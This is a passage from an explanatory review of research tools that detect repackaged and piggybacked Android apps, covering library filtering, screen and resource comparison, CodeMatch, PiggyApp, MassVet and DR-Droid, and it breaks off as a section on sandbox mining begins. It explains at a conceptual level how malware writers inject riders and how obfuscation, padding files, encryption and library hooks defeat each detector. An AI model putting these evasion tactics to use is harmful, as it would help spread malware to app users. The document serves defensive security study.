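The score is the number of identical methods divided by the number of methods in the smaller app. If two apps share 300 library methods and each has 50 methods of its own, none of which match, the score is 300/350, or 86%. Without the library methods, the score is 0/50.

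Libraries can also make a copy look less similar to the original. Li and colleagues knew that another pair consisted of an original app and a piggybacked version, in which the repackager had replaced one advertising library with another. The two apps were 47% similar when the comparison included libraries and 84% similar when it excluded them.

Li and colleagues also removed libraries from two larger groups of app pairs. Of 1,100 pairs with a similarity above 80%, 71 fell below the threshold. The researchers checked ten of these by hand and found no real piggybacking. Of 761 pairs with a similarity below 50%, only two rose above 80%, including the pair with the replaced advertising library. In this collection, libraries caused false alarms much more often than they hid copies. But the researchers had selected the pairs by their scores, so 71 out of 1,100 isn't an estimate of the error rate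 in an app market.

### Lists of known libraries

The simplest remedy is to list common libraries and remove them before comparing apps. DroidMOSS used such a list for advertising libraries. Li and colleagues found that the earlier lists they reviewed often had fewer than 100 entries, so they built a longer one from about 1.5 million Google Play apps.

They began with package names, the labels developers use to group code, such as com.google.ads. They kept names that appeared in more than ten apps and removed those that seemed to come from obfuscation, which often replaces a name with a single letter. For each remaining name, they compared the code in ten random pairs of apps. They counted a package as a library if at least one pair had nearly the same code in that package (above 90% similarity) but almost nothing else in common (below 10%). The second condition is necessary because two copies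 of the same app share all their packages, including the ones the developer wrote.

This produced the list of 1,113 libraries. With looser conditions the list grew to 5,509, but it probably included more code that didn't come from libraries. Any library missing from the list stays in the comparison, and code listed by mistake is removed even if it would reveal a copy.

A list of names is also easy to exploit. DroidKungFu hid its payload in packages with Google names, so a detector that excluded every such package would miss it. DNADroid instead recognises library files by their hashes. If someone adds malicious code to a known library, the hash changes and the code stays in the comparison. But the hash also changes when the library's developer releases a new version or an app's developer obfuscates the library, so a list of hashes needs constant updating and will still miss many genuine copies.

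### Removing code that many apps share

AnDarwin doesn't need a list because it ignores any feature that appears in more than 250 apps, on the assumption that code this common comes from a library or is routine. This removed only 4.3% of the distinct features, but they were the ones that appeared most often. The average number of features per app fell from 2,045 to 148, and about 34,000 apps had no features left, so AnDarwin couldn't compare them with anything.

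Crussell and colleagues chose the limit of 250 by looking at method signatures (a method's name and the types of data it takes and returns). Library code tends to have the same signatures in every app, while unrelated methods with similar vectors usually have different ones. At this limit, at least half of the excluded features showed the pattern they expected of library code. They note that a market could adjust the limit.

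Any such limit will keep some library code and discard some code that isn't from a library. Code from a library that only 100 apps use will remain and may make those apps look related. If repackagers copy a popular game 300 times, AnDarwin will treat the game's own code as a library and discard it, so the most heavily copied apps could be among the hardest to detect. AnDarwin would also discard a malicious payload added to several hundred apps.

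### How well newer tools recognise libraries

Researchers have since built many tools that only detect libraries, and a repackaging detector could use one to filter out library code. *Revisiting Third-Party Library Detection* (Gu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested ten of these tools on 946 apps whose libraries had been identified from the source projects. It rated each tool by its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is high only if both are high. The best tool, LibPecker, scored 60.15%, and the worst scored 2.26%.

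Gu and colleagues also made the task easier for LibPecker. It was too slow to search the full database of more than 13,000 library files, so they gave it a short list that included the correct answers. The best score among the tools that searched the whole database was 28.31%. None of the ten tools detected libraries that contained only metadata for Kotlin, a programming language that many Android developers now use instead of Java.

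Part of the difficulty comes from R8, Google's standard tool for preparing Android apps for release. R8 deletes code that the app doesn't use, rewrites some of the rest to run faster and can replace names in the code with meaningless ones. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Functional Modeling for Android Third-Party Library Detection*, found that after deletion and rewriting, on average, only 34.6% of a library's classes (groups of related methods) and 16.7% of its methods remained in the app. A detection tool that requires most of a library to be present will miss it.

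R8 also changes the opcodes in the methods that remain. In one example, it copied the contents of a short method into the method that called it, and the opcode similarity between the original and rewritten versions was 52.6%. By comparison, two methods from different libraries, which did different things, had an opcode similarity of 87.5%.

Fan and colleagues built a tool called LibFan to deal with both problems. It uses a language model trained on pairs of original and rewritten methods to recognise methods that do the same thing. It also divides each library into parts with related functions and looks for the best-matching part instead of the whole library. They compiled 200 apps with and without R8's changes, used 20 for training and another 20 to adjust the settings, and tested four tools on the rest:

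| Tool | F1 without R8's changes | F1 with deletion, rewriting and renaming |
|---|---|---|
| LibPecker | 81.3% | 1.7% |
| LibScan | 87.9% | 16.2% |
| LibHunter | 91.2% | 49.3% |
| LibFan | 94.2% | 81.3% |

LibPecker did much worse here than in the study by Gu and colleagues, probably because their collection includes many apps from before R8 became standard. LibFan's score is promising, but it comes from the tool's developers and covers only 46 libraries. LibFan was also much less reliable at identifying library versions, with an F1 score of 47.6%.

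These failures probably matter less when a repackaging detector compares a copy with its true original. The repackager starts from the finished APK, so the copy contains the library code as R8 left it, and the two apps will match whether or not the filter recognises the library. The greater risk is that a missed library makes two unrelated apps look alike. R8 may reduce this risk too, because different apps use different parts of a library, so R8 will leave different code in each. None of these studies measured how much R8 affects the detection of repackaged apps.

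## ViewDroid and FSquaDRA: comparing screens and resource files

A repackager who expects an app market to compare code can run the copied app through an obfuscator, a program that rewrites code without changing what it does. Some comparison tools fail even if the obfuscator only changes names. For example, SimiDroid pairs methods by name before comparing their instructions, so renaming makes it unusable, according to *Back to the Binary* in the hacker magazine Phrack.

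ViewDroid, FSquaDRA and DroidEagle try to get around code obfuscation by comparing the parts of an app that users see. CodeMatch, a later system, still compares code but first removes the details that obfuscators usually change.

### Testing detectors on obfuscated apps

*A Framework for Evaluating Mobile App Repackaging Detection Algorithms* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2013) describes a way to test how well detectors cope with obfuscation. The framework converts an app's Dalvik bytecode to Java bytecode, runs an obfuscator on it and converts the result back. A detector then compares the obfuscated app with the original. Since one was made from the other, a low similarity score means that the detector would miss a real copy.

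They tried 39 obfuscators on 20 apps, and 36 of them worked on every app. They tested only Androguard, because no other detector's source code was public. Its average score was 0.96 out of 1 after an obfuscator that renames registers (the slots in which a method stores its data), but 0.65 after one that merges methods and 0.56 after one that interleaves them. A detector with a threshold of 0.7 would miss a typical copy made with either of the last two. Applying several obfuscators in a row lowered the scores further.

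Among obfuscators that didn't encrypt the code, Method Madness produced the lowest score, 0.43. This probably exaggerates the danger, because Huang and colleagues counted a test as successful if the conversion process didn't crash, whether or not the app still worked. In later tests, most apps no longer ran after Method Madness was applied.

They also showed how an obfuscator could disrupt the dependence graphs that DNADroid compares, although they didn't test DNADroid. In the earlier method that multiplies a price by a quantity, an obfuscator can add a statement that copies the price into a second variable, then use the copy in the multiplication. The total stays the same, but the multiplication now depends on the new statement instead of directly on the one that reads the price. One of the three original edges is gone, so the new graph no longer contains the old one.

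### Why a copy usually looks like the original

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2014) argue in *ViewDroid* that repackagers want to benefit from the original app's popularity and therefore keep its look and feel. A user looking for a well-known game won't install one that looks different, or won't keep it for long. Obfuscators change the code but not the screens, so a detector that compares screens should still recognise the copy.

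This argument is strongest for malware and for copies that pose as the original. Someone who copies a little-known game for its code and publishes it under a new name has less reason to keep the pictures.

### How ViewDroid compares screens

ViewDroid represents an app as a graph with one node for each screen. An arrow connects screen A to screen B if the phone can switch from A to B. ViewDroid builds the graph without running the app:

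1. It finds the activities, the components that each provide a screen.
2. It looks for calls to the standard Android functions that open another activity, works out which activity each call opens, and draws an arrow.
3. It labels each node with the set of Android-specific functions that the screen's code calls. It records only whether a function appears, so repeating a call changes nothing.
4. It labels each arrow with the user action that triggers the switch, such as a click.

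The labels leave out the position and number of buttons, because a repackager can easily change both. ViewDroid therefore compares how the screens are connected and what they do, not what they look like. MassVet, a later system, also uses the structure of an app's screens.

To compare two apps, ViewDroid uses subgraph isomorphism, as DNADroid does, but on one small graph per app instead of one graph per method. Two screens can only match if their sets of functions overlap enough, and two arrows only if the same kind of action triggers them. The score is

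similarity = m / min(n_A, n_B),

where m is the number of matched screens and n_A and n_B are the numbers of screens in the two apps. ViewDroid reports a pair if the score is at least 0.7 and different developers signed the apps.

Zhang and colleagues give the example of a Sudoku app with seven screens. A copy adds one screen for advertisements and four for social networking, which makes 12. If all seven original screens match, the score is 7/7, or 1, despite the additions.

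To save time, ViewDroid skips a pair if one graph is at least three times as large as the other. A repackager can therefore evade detection by adding enough screens, even if the score would have caught the copy. If the copier had added 14 screens instead of five to the Sudoku app's original seven, the copy would have 21, and ViewDroid would not compare it with the original.

### ViewDroid's results

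Zhang and colleagues collected 10,311 popular apps from Google Play and compared 573,872 pairs within the same categories. ViewDroid found 542 repackaging pairs. These involved 480 apps, including the originals, or 4.7% of the collection. VirusTotal flagged 93 of the 480 as malware, mostly aggressive adware.

The researchers checked the pairs ViewDroid reported by running the apps and reading their code. They found 129 false matches, about a fifth of the total, and excluded most of them by ignoring screens from known advertising libraries. In a smaller test on flashlight apps, three of one app's four screens came from an advertising library. Other apps with the same library matched those three screens and scored 0.75. Shared libraries can therefore cause false matches when comparing screens as well as code.

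The ViewDroid paper measured missed copies using 901 pairs that another research group had labelled as repackaged. The tool didn't report 33 of them. On inspection, 21 of the 33 weren't repackaged pairs, and ten of those were different apps that only shared a malicious payload. That left 12 real misses, or 1.3% of the 901 pairs. In these 12, both apps had large additions of their own, such as different social networking screens around the same ninja game.

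The 1.3% applies only to apps with more than three screens, because the researchers left out the rest. *CodeMatch* later reported that 44.3% of a random sample of 1,000 apps had fewer than three screens, so ViewDroid can't reliably compare a large share of apps.

Obfuscation barely lowered ViewDroid's scores. The researchers applied 39 obfuscators, three of them from a second toolkit, to 50 ordinary apps and 50 malware samples from the Genome collection. The average score stayed at 1.00 for 35 of the obfuscators, and Method Madness lowered it only to 0.92. Applying three obfuscators in a row lowered it to about 0.91. Most of the Androguard scores they used for comparison came from the 2013 study and its 20 apps, so the two sets of scores aren't strictly comparable, but the gap between them is large.

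The exception was an obfuscator that encrypts the app's classes and decrypts them only when the app runs. It reduced ViewDroid's score to 0 and Androguard's to 0.03. ViewDroid builds its graph from the code, so it finds no screens when the code is encrypted.

A repackager who knows how ViewDroid works could also insert a dummy screen between two connected ones or split one screen into two. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this, but they say it would take many changes and slow the app down, and that they hadn't seen anyone do it.

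### How FSquaDRA compares files

*FSquaDRA* (Zhauniarovich, Gadyatskaya and colleagues, 2014) starts from the same idea about look and feel, but it counts the files two APKs have in common instead of analysing their code. A copy of a game will normally contain the same pictures and sounds, even if the repackager has rewritten much of the code.

It doesn't need to open the files to do this. The older Android signing method stores a hash of every file in the APK, and Zhauniarovich and colleagues use these ready-made hashes. (An APK signed only with the newer method doesn't contain them, so a tool would have to calculate them itself.) FSquaDRA treats each app as a set of hashes and calculates the Jaccard index, which AnDarwin also used:

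J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The top counts the hashes that both apps have, and the bottom those that at least one of them has.

Suppose an app has 20 files. A repackager changes the code, the manifest and the icon, and adds two pictures for advertisements. The two apps share 17 files. Three files are only in the original, and five are only in the copy, so the index is 17/(17 + 3 + 5), or 0.68.

FSquaDRA compared every pair among 55,000 apps, about 1.5 billion pairs, in 80 hours on a laptop. That is more than 5,000 pairs per second, while DNADroid compared less than one per minute.

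It is also easy to defeat. If the repackager in the example adds another 60 useless files, the index falls to 17/85, or 0.2. Dividing by the size of the smaller app, as ViewDroid does, would give 17/20 however many files the repackager added. But it wouldn't help if the repackager changed the existing files. Altering one pixel in a picture changes its hash completely, and a short program could do this to every picture in the app without any visible effect. FSquaDRA's recall on RePack, a later benchmark, was only 11%.

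Zhauniarovich and colleagues tested FSquaDRA by comparing its scores with Androguard's on randomly chosen pairs of apps, and found a strong positive correlation. This is fairly weak evidence that FSquaDRA detects copies, because Androguard makes mistakes and the test can't show how FSquaDRA performs on copies that Androguard misses. A different method would be most useful for those copies.

### DroidEagle's comparison of layouts

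*DroidEagle* (Sun, Li and Lui, 2015) compares layout files, which describe the arrangement of a screen. A layout file is a tree. Containers hold other elements, and the leaves are what the user sees, such as buttons, text and checkboxes. DroidEagle measures the edit distance between two layouts, counted in elements. It ignores invisible elements, because a repackager could add any number of them without changing the screen.

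An app usually has many layouts. DroidEagle uses the smallest distance between any layout in one app and any layout in the other, so a single copied screen is enough for a match. This helps detect phishing apps, which may imitate only a bank's login screen and share nothing else with the bank's app. ViewDroid would probably miss these. But two unrelated apps could also match if they include the same library's login screen. DroidEagle ignores layouts with few elements, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

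Many games draw their own graphics and have hardly any layout files. For these games, DroidEagle compares images using perceptual hashes. Unlike FSquaDRA's hashes, perceptual hashes change only slightly when an image changes slightly.

Sun and colleagues compared 500 apps from Google Play with 99,626 files from Chinese app markets and cloud storage. In about three hours they found 1,298 that looked similar to one of the 500. Many were games with the paid features unlocked, and an antivirus product flagged 25 as malware. But not all 1,298 were repackaged. Several matches for Angry Birds carried the genuine certificate of its developer, Rovio, so they were unmodified copies or other official versions.

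DroidEagle also has a quicker method for phones. It removes the leaves from the layout tree and hashes the remaining containers, which takes about 0.8 seconds per app, compared with 61.8 seconds for fuzzy hashing of the code. But very simple layouts leave almost nothing to hash. The hash the researchers list for the FakeMart malware family begins with the same digits as the MD5 hash of an empty string, so apparently nothing was left, and any other layout that simple would get the same hash.

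They then changed the Twitter app in six ways and tested both methods against their own versions of DroidMOSS's fuzzy hashing and DNADroid's dependence graphs:

| Change | Layout distance | Layout hash | Fuzzy hashing | Dependence graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a malicious class | detected | detected | detected | detected |
| Add useless instructions to one class | detected | detected | detected | detected |
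| Add useless instructions to every class | detected | detected | missed | detected |
| Split a method across several classes | detected | detected | missed | missed |
| Add a button | detected | detected | detected | detected |
| Change the type of one container | detected | missed | detected | detected |

The results support the argument for comparing appearance, but they come from one app, and four of the six changes don't affect the layout. Sun and colleagues say a repackager wouldn't change a container because that would make the screen untidy. But a careful repackager could presumably wrap the screen's contents in an extra container, which would change the hash without necessarily changing how the screen looks.

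### Apps made from the same template

Two apps can look alike without either being a copy of the other. Online services let people build an app by filling in a template, and some developers reuse their own template for dozens of apps. *Clone or Relative?* (2016) calls such apps "relatives", presents a system for separating them from clones, and applies it to more than 1.3 million apps.

In ViewDroid's results, the categories with the highest rates of repackaging were books and comics, which together supplied 191 of the 542 pairs. Zhang and colleagues explain that people use ready-made products to convert e-books into apps, and that ViewDroid reports two apps from the same converter as a pair. They count these as correct detections because the apps share code and screens. But two people who use the same converter haven't copied each other, so the 4.7% figure overestimates the share of apps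 involved in repackaging.

Comparing signing keys rules out pairs of apps from a single developer, but not pairs from different customers of an app-building service who each sign with their own key.

### CodeMatch's alternative

Glanz, Amann and colleagues (2017), in *CodeMatch*, object that a repackager can fool ViewDroid with fake screens and FSquaDRA with a few extra files. They returned to comparing code, but in a form that leaves out what obfuscators change. CodeMatch works in five steps:

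1. It excludes apps made with known app-building services, about 2.4% of all apps, which it recognises from a list of 40 package name prefixes.
2. It removes library code with a tool called LibDetect.
3. It excludes apps with less than about 300 lines of remaining code.
4. It rewrites the rest in a simplified form and makes a fuzzy hash of it.
5. It reports two apps as repackaged if their hashes are more than 30% similar and their signing keys differ.

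The simplified form contains no method names or text. It replaces each class name with a list of the standard Android and Java classes it builds on, because an obfuscator can't rename those. Instructions that load a value become "load", and comparisons and jumps become "if", with a note of whether the jump goes forwards or backwards. CodeMatch then sorts the methods and classes by size, so moving them around has little effect. In DroidMOSS, moving classes can change the fingerprint.

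LibDetect looks for libraries one method at a time. It tries the exact bytecode first and moves to more simplified forms only if it finds no match. On 1,000 apps from five stores, its recall was 87.2% and its precision 80.2%. The list of common libraries by Li and colleagues had a precision of 99.6% but a recall of only 9.3%. LibDetect's lower precision means it removes some of the app's own code by mistake, but this probably does limited harm, because it will tend to remove the same code from the original and the copy.

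Glanz and colleagues compared CodeMatch with other detectors on 1,000 pairs of apps that had very similar descriptions but different signing keys. They ran both apps in each pair and decided by hand whether one was a repackaged version of the other. They report that CodeMatch found up to 50% more obfuscated and repackaged apps than ViewDroid, FSquaDRA, DroidMOSS and a fourth system. They had to rebuild DroidMOSS and the fourth system from their published descriptions, so these versions may perform differently from the originals.

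The test would have excluded copies with new descriptions, and the researchers judged the pairs partly by whether the screens looked alike. If anything, this should have favoured ViewDroid and FSquaDRA, which makes CodeMatch's lead more convincing. But we can't learn much from the test about copies that a repackager has made to look different, where comparing code should have its greatest advantage.

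Glanz and colleagues estimate that about 15% of apps in Android stores are repackaged. This is three times ViewDroid's figure, but that figure came only from popular apps on Google Play.

CodeMatch can't handle encrypted classes either. FSquaDRA and DroidEagle could still match an app with encrypted classes to the original if the repackager left enough of the pictures or layouts unchanged.

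## PiggyApp and MassVet: finding the injected code

To judge whether a copied app is harmful, a market's reviewers need to know what the copier added. If they have the original, they can remove the code the two apps share and inspect the rest. In a market with a million apps, a program must first find the right app to compare, then distinguish an injected payload from ordinary differences such as a newer advertising kit. PiggyApp (2013) and MassVet (2015) automate both steps.

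### How PiggyApp divides an app

PiggyApp relies on the carrier being able to work without the rider. Zhou and four co-authors, who presented the system in *Fast, Scalable Detection of Piggybacked Mobile Applications*, therefore expected a rider to have few connections with the rest of the code. In a chess app, the parts that handle the board, the rules and the computer opponent constantly call one another. Code added to send text messages may need only one call from the game to start it.

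PiggyApp links two packages if code in one calls the other's methods, extends its classes or uses its data. It gives some kinds of link more weight than others, then merges strongly linked packages into modules. The primary module provides the app's main functions, while advertising kits and riders usually end up in separate modules.

An original and its piggybacked copy should have the same primary module, so PiggyApp compares only primary modules. The payload is in a different module, so a large payload doesn't lower the similarity score the way it does in DroidMOSS. Dividing the app into modules also lets an analyst look for the rider in the modules that the copy has and the original lacks.

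PiggyApp describes each primary module by a list of features, such as the permissions it uses and the Android functions it calls, and calculates the distance between lists. Because these distances obey the triangle inequality, the program can skip most comparisons. If app A is 0.1 away from a reference app and app B is 0.8 away from it, A and B must be at least 0.7 apart, so the program can rule out the pair without comparing them. The search time grows roughly with N log N, as AnDarwin's does.

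Zhou's team applied PiggyApp to about 85,000 apps collected from several markets in 2011. Depending on the market, 0.97% to 2.7% of the apps were piggybacked, or between about 800 and 2,300 apps in total. These figures include apps whose riders only showed advertisements. They leave out any piggybacked app whose carrier wasn't in the collection, so the true share was probably higher.

### MassVet's two comparisons

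*Finding Unknown Malice in 10 Seconds* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2015) describes MassVet, which lets an app market check each new upload against everything it already carries, without needing to know which app is the original. Its designers expected malware writers to attach similar payloads to many different apps, a practice that leaves two kinds of evidence.

The difference analysis looks for apps on the market whose screens are structured like the upload's. If a match comes from a different developer, the two apps may have a common origin, so MassVet removes the code they share and examines the rest. Neither app has to be the original. If two people each add a different payload to the same torch app, comparing the copies will expose both payloads.

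The commonality analysis instead looks for code that the upload shares with apps that should be unrelated to it. If a torch app, a recipe collection and a racing game from three developers all contain the same 40 methods, and those methods don't come from a known library, someone may have injected the same code into all three. This works even if the market has never carried the original apps, as long as the injected code has appeared before.

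Most shared code is harmless, so the results depend on how well MassVet filters it out. The system removes known libraries, ignores overlaps between apps signed with the same certificate, and discards code that also appears in apps believed to be legitimate. The remaining code is suspicious because of where it appears. MassVet therefore doesn't need a description of malware, and in principle it can detect a payload that no antivirus company has seen.

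### Turning a graph into a number

MassVet searches both screens and methods to check one upload against a million apps. It represents an app's screens as a graph, much as ViewDroid does, and each method as a control-flow graph. In a control-flow graph, a node is a block of instructions that always run one after another, and an edge is a possible jump from one block to the next. Matching graphs directly would take far too long, so MassVet reduces each graph to a number.

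It does this by calculating a kind of centre of gravity. Each node gets coordinates that describe its place in the graph, such as its position in the running order, and a weight that depends on how much it contains. In simplified form, the centre along one coordinate is

centre = Σ wᵢxᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

where xᵢ is the coordinate of node i and wᵢ is its weight. Take a method with three blocks, in positions 1, 2 and 3, that contain 4, 10 and 6 instructions. The centre is (4 × 1 + 10 × 2 + 6 × 3)/20, or 2.10. If a repackager adds one instruction to the last block, it moves to 45/21, or 2.14. A small change to the graph moves the centre only slightly.

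MassVet combines the coordinates of each graph's centre into a single value and keeps these values in a sorted list. Similar graphs are close together in the list, so a binary search can find them in about 30 steps even among a billion values. Two unrelated methods can have almost the same value by chance, especially if they are short, so a single match is weak evidence that two methods are related.

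### MassVet's results

Chen and colleagues ran MassVet on nearly 1.2 million apps from 33 markets, and it checked each app within ten seconds. It flagged 127,429 apps, or more than one in ten.

There were too many flagged apps to examine by hand, so the researchers sent them to VirusTotal, whose antivirus products confirmed about 72% of the flags. The researchers then studied a sample of the rest themselves and estimated that 9.46% of all the flags were false.

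That estimate depends heavily on the hand-checked sample. VirusTotal did not confirm about 28% of the flagged apps, so a false detection rate of 9.46% implies that roughly two thirds of those unconfirmed apps were harmful. MassVet therefore finds a lot of malware that commercial antivirus products miss, provided the researchers judged the sample correctly. If they were too quick to call apps malicious, the false detection rate could be as high as 28%. Even at 9.46%, about 12,000 of the flagged apps were harmless, so a market would need to review flagged apps before removing any.

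### How malware writers attach a rider

PiggyApp and MassVet both assume that malware writers change little of the carrier and reuse their riders. Li, Li and colleagues (2016) tested this assumption on pairs of original and piggybacked apps in *Ungrafting Malicious Code from Piggybacked Android Apps*.

The researchers sent more than two million apps to VirusTotal and counted an app as malware if at least one antivirus product flagged it. They found 543,002 pairs in which a harmless app and a malicious app had the same package name. Removing pairs signed with the same certificate left 71,206. They then kept only pairs in which both apps also had the same version number and required the same version of Android's development kit. This left 1,497 pairs, and in 1,031 of them the malicious app contained new methods.

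In 610 of the 1,497 pairs, the copy contained all of the original's code unchanged. Where the malware writer had modified existing methods, the median number modified was one. In the 1,031 pairs with new code, the added methods made up a median of about 20% of the total.

The new apps contained 504,838 added methods. Of these, 39% appeared unchanged in more than one piggybacked app, and 124 appeared in more than 100 apps. This supports MassVet's commonality analysis, which can recognise a rider from code its author has reused. But some of the repeated methods may have come from advertising kits, which MassVet is designed to filter out.

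Li and colleagues required the apps in each pair to have the same version number because they assumed that malware writers do as little work as possible. Their collection therefore misses careful malware writers who renamed the package or changed the version, so the study can't show how common they are. Counting an app as malware when only one antivirus product flags it also lets in doubtful cases. *AndroZoo++* gives the example of a jigsaw puzzle app, full of ordinary advertising kits, that four products flagged and others, including McAfee, did not.

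Li and colleagues use the term "hook" for the code that connects the carrier to the rider. In the simplest case, a method in the carrier calls a method in the rider. Malware writers often put this call in a library that the carrier already includes. In 53 of 500 piggybacked apps, they put it in the code of Unity, a game-building program that many developers use. In 14 of those 53, the call led to a package named com.gamegod. Calls in the code of Corona, another tool for building games, led to the same package.

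Using a library means the malware writer doesn't have to understand each game. Once they know where to insert the call in Unity's code, they can write a script that does the same to any game that includes it. *Understanding Android app piggybacking* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2017), a later study by the same group, also concluded that malware writers show little sophistication, often automate the work and often insert the call in library code. It found, contrary to common belief, that they also change resource files extensively. That is a problem for FSquaDRA, which relies on a copy keeping most of the original's files unchanged.

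A rider can also start without a call from the carrier. Some malware writers edit the manifest so that the app's icon opens their own screen first. In a piggybacked copy of the game Labyrinth, the opening screen belonged to a package called com.loading instead of the game's own. Others register a broadcast receiver so that Android starts the rider when a certain event occurs. Among the 1,031 piggybacked apps, 696 listened for the installation of another app, compared with 66 of the originals, and 681 listened for changes in the phone's network connection, compared with 36 of the originals.

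### Signs of a rider in the manifest

These additions make it possible to suspect piggybacking without seeing the original. Li and colleagues compared the manifests of the 1,031 pairs and found that 914 of the copies requested new permissions. For example, 482 copies added the permission to draw over other apps, which only 32 originals had requested.

Many malware writers also added entries without checking what was already there. The Labyrinth copy twice requested permission to keep the phone awake. In all, 619 copies requested some permission more than once, compared with 91 originals. A developer has no reason to do this, so the duplicates suggest that a script pasted in a standard block of text.

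Li and colleagues trained a classifier on these signs and on code features such as the variety of package names. A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new cases into categories. In tests on their own pairs, their classifier had 97% precision and 97% recall. The researchers suspected that these results were too good and that it had learned peculiarities of their collection.

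They then tried the classifier on 1,000 randomly chosen apps, 350 of which were malware by their definition. It flagged 130 of these and 160 of the other 650. Some of the 160 may have been harmless copies with an added advertising kit, and an antivirus product later flagged two of the 160 as malware. But a market that used this classifier to remove apps would have removed about a quarter of those that no antivirus product had flagged.

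The researchers looked for the carriers of the 130 malicious apps among 1.4 million harmless ones and found 53. The other 77 could be mistakes, or their carriers could be missing from the collection.

### Ranking the packages

Once an app is under suspicion, an analyst has to find the rider in it. Li and colleagues draw a graph in which each node is a package and each arrow shows how often one package calls another. They then calculate four values for each package:

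- v₁ is the number of calls to it from other packages.
- v₂ is the number of packages that call it.
- v₃ is the number of steps to the most distant package it can reach.
- v₄ adds up the calls made by the package and by everything it can reach.

A rider's entry point should have low values for v₁ and v₂, because little or nothing in the carrier calls it. It should have high values for v₃ and v₄, because malware writers tend to hide the harmful code several calls away from the hook. The score for package p is

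score(p) = [1 − v₁(p)/Σv₁] + [1 − v₂(p)/Σv₂] + v₃(p)/Σv₃ + v₄(p)/Σv₄,

where each sum runs over all the packages in the app. If an app has 100 calls between packages and only one of them goes to the rider's entry point, the first term is 0.99. For a game engine that receives 60 of the calls, it is 0.40.

The program also rejects a candidate if it and the carrier's packages call each other, because mutual calls are common among packages written for one purpose but unusual between a rider and its carrier. On 500 piggybacked apps, the highest-scoring package belonged to the rider in 68.4% of cases, and the accuracy for the top five packages was 83%. An analyst can therefore often start with a handful of packages instead of the whole app. The researchers could measure this accuracy only because they had the 500 original apps and could subtract their code from the piggybacked versions.

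### Classifying the parts of one app separately

A malware detector can also examine an app without comparing it with any other. Most such detectors look at the app as a whole, so the carrier's harmless code hides the rider's. Tian, Yao and colleagues, in *Detection of Repackaged Android Malware with Code-Heterogeneity Features*, deal with this by dividing the app into unconnected regions and judging each one on its own. Their program, DR-Droid, works as follows:

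1. It draws a graph with one node for each class. Two classes are connected if one calls the other's methods, uses its data or explicitly starts it as a component.
2. It picks a class and collects everything connected to it, directly or through other classes. This is one region. It repeats the process until every class belongs to a region.
3. It counts three kinds of features in each region: functions that respond to the user, such as a tap on a button; calls to sensitive functions, such as the one that reads the phone's identification number; and the permissions that the code uses.
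4. A classifier labels each region as benign or malicious. If an app has regions of both kinds, DR-Droid reports it as suspected repackaged malware.

The user-interaction features matter because riders usually work in the background. One such feature, the coverage rate, is the share of a region's methods that user-interaction functions call directly. If these functions directly call four of a region's seven methods, the rate is 4/7, or 57%.

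A sample of DroidKungFu shows why dividing the app helps. The carrier has 16 functions that respond to taps and none of the sensitive features that Tian and colleagues list. The rider, the fake Google search module described earlier, has 13 classes and only two functions that respond to taps, but it reads the phone's identification number and system logs and writes to files. In the whole app, 18 functions respond to taps, and the sensitive calls look like a small part of a normal interactive program. A classifier that used the same features on the whole app labelled it benign, while DR-Droid labelled the rider malicious.

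### How well DR-Droid worked

Tian and colleagues trained the classifier on 3,325 single-region apps, 1,819 benign and 1,506 malicious. They tested it on 621 piggybacked samples from three families in the Genome collection. For comparison, they ran the same kind of classifier with the same features on whole apps.

| Family | Samples | Missed by DR-Droid | Missed by the whole-app classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
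| Geinimi | 62 | 0% | 19.36% |
| DroidKungFu | 374 | 1.07% | 9.89% |
| AnserverBot | 185 | 0% | 1.62% |
| Average of the three rates | | 0.35% | 10.29% |

Tian and colleagues describe this as a thirtyfold improvement. Their averages give each family the same weight, even though DroidKungFu has six times as many samples as Geinimi. Their DroidKungFu figures are also inconsistent. They report that the whole-app classifier missed 12 of the 374 samples, which is 3.2%, but they give the rate as 9.89%, which would be 37 samples. Across all 621 samples, DR-Droid missed four and the whole-app classifier missed either 27 or 52, depending on which DroidKungFu figure is right. By this count, the improvement is between sevenfold and thirteenfold.

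That is still large, but the test was fairly easy because all three families date from 2010 and 2011, and some of the training malware came from the same Genome collection. The results don't show how DR-Droid would do with later riders.

To measure false alarms, Tian and colleagues collected 1,617 popular apps from Google Play and picked out those with at least two large regions. VirusTotal found nothing wrong with 135 of these, and DR-Droid flagged four of the 135, or 2.96%. That rate excludes an aggressive advertising kit called Adlantis, which tries to read private data and doesn't interact with the user. Including Adlantis raised the rate to 5.18%. More ordinary kits, such as Google's AdMob, didn't affect the rate.

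It is debatable whether flagging Adlantis is a mistake. The kit behaves much like a rider, and DR-Droid cannot detect that the app's own developer chose to include it. Comparing the app with an original would show that the kit was not injected, because it would be in both.

The researchers also ran DR-Droid on 1,979 apps released in 2015, and it raised 127 alarms. They studied some by hand and described four apps they judged malicious, two of which VirusTotal had missed. One was a mortgage calculator whose only problem was an advertising kit that collected private information. They didn't check all 127 alarms, so the share that were correct is unknown.

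### When the rider is connected to the carrier

DR-Droid can separate a rider from its carrier only if the two have no detectable connection. Tian and colleagues state that all the repackaged malware in the existing dataset met this condition. The condition fits riders that Android starts through a broadcast receiver, like the one in the DroidKungFu sample. But if the hook is a call from the carrier, as in the games where Unity's code calls com.gamegod, that call joins the two regions, and the rider's features mix with the carrier's again.

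PiggyApp handles this better because it merges packages only if the links between them are strong. But someone has to choose how strong the links must be, and Tian and colleagues object that PiggyApp's rules for dividing apps come from observation and may not hold in general.

Tian and colleagues think malware writers are unlikely to deliberately connect their code to the carrier, because they would need to know in detail how the original app runs. But a malware writer who hooks the rider into a library such as Unity doesn't need that knowledge.

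DR-Droid can also make the opposite mistake and split code that belongs together. A Java program can build a method's name as text while it runs and then call the method by that name, a technique called reflection. DR-Droid doesn't detect these calls, so it leaves the connections out of its graph. Like ViewDroid, it can't draw its graph if the code is encrypted, unless another tool first recovers the code from the phone's memory. It also can't classify a payload that arrives later through an update attack.

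## Sandbox mining: comparing what two apps do when run

A phone has to decrypt encrypted code before running it, and a payload that arrives after installation has to run before it can do harm. Running an app and recording what it does may therefore reveal things that a comparison of APK files would miss. Sandbox mining runs an original app and a suspected copy, and compares the sensitive functions that each one calls. These are Android functions that give access to private data and other protected resources, such as the phone's location or identification number, and an obfuscator can't rename them as it can the app's own methods.

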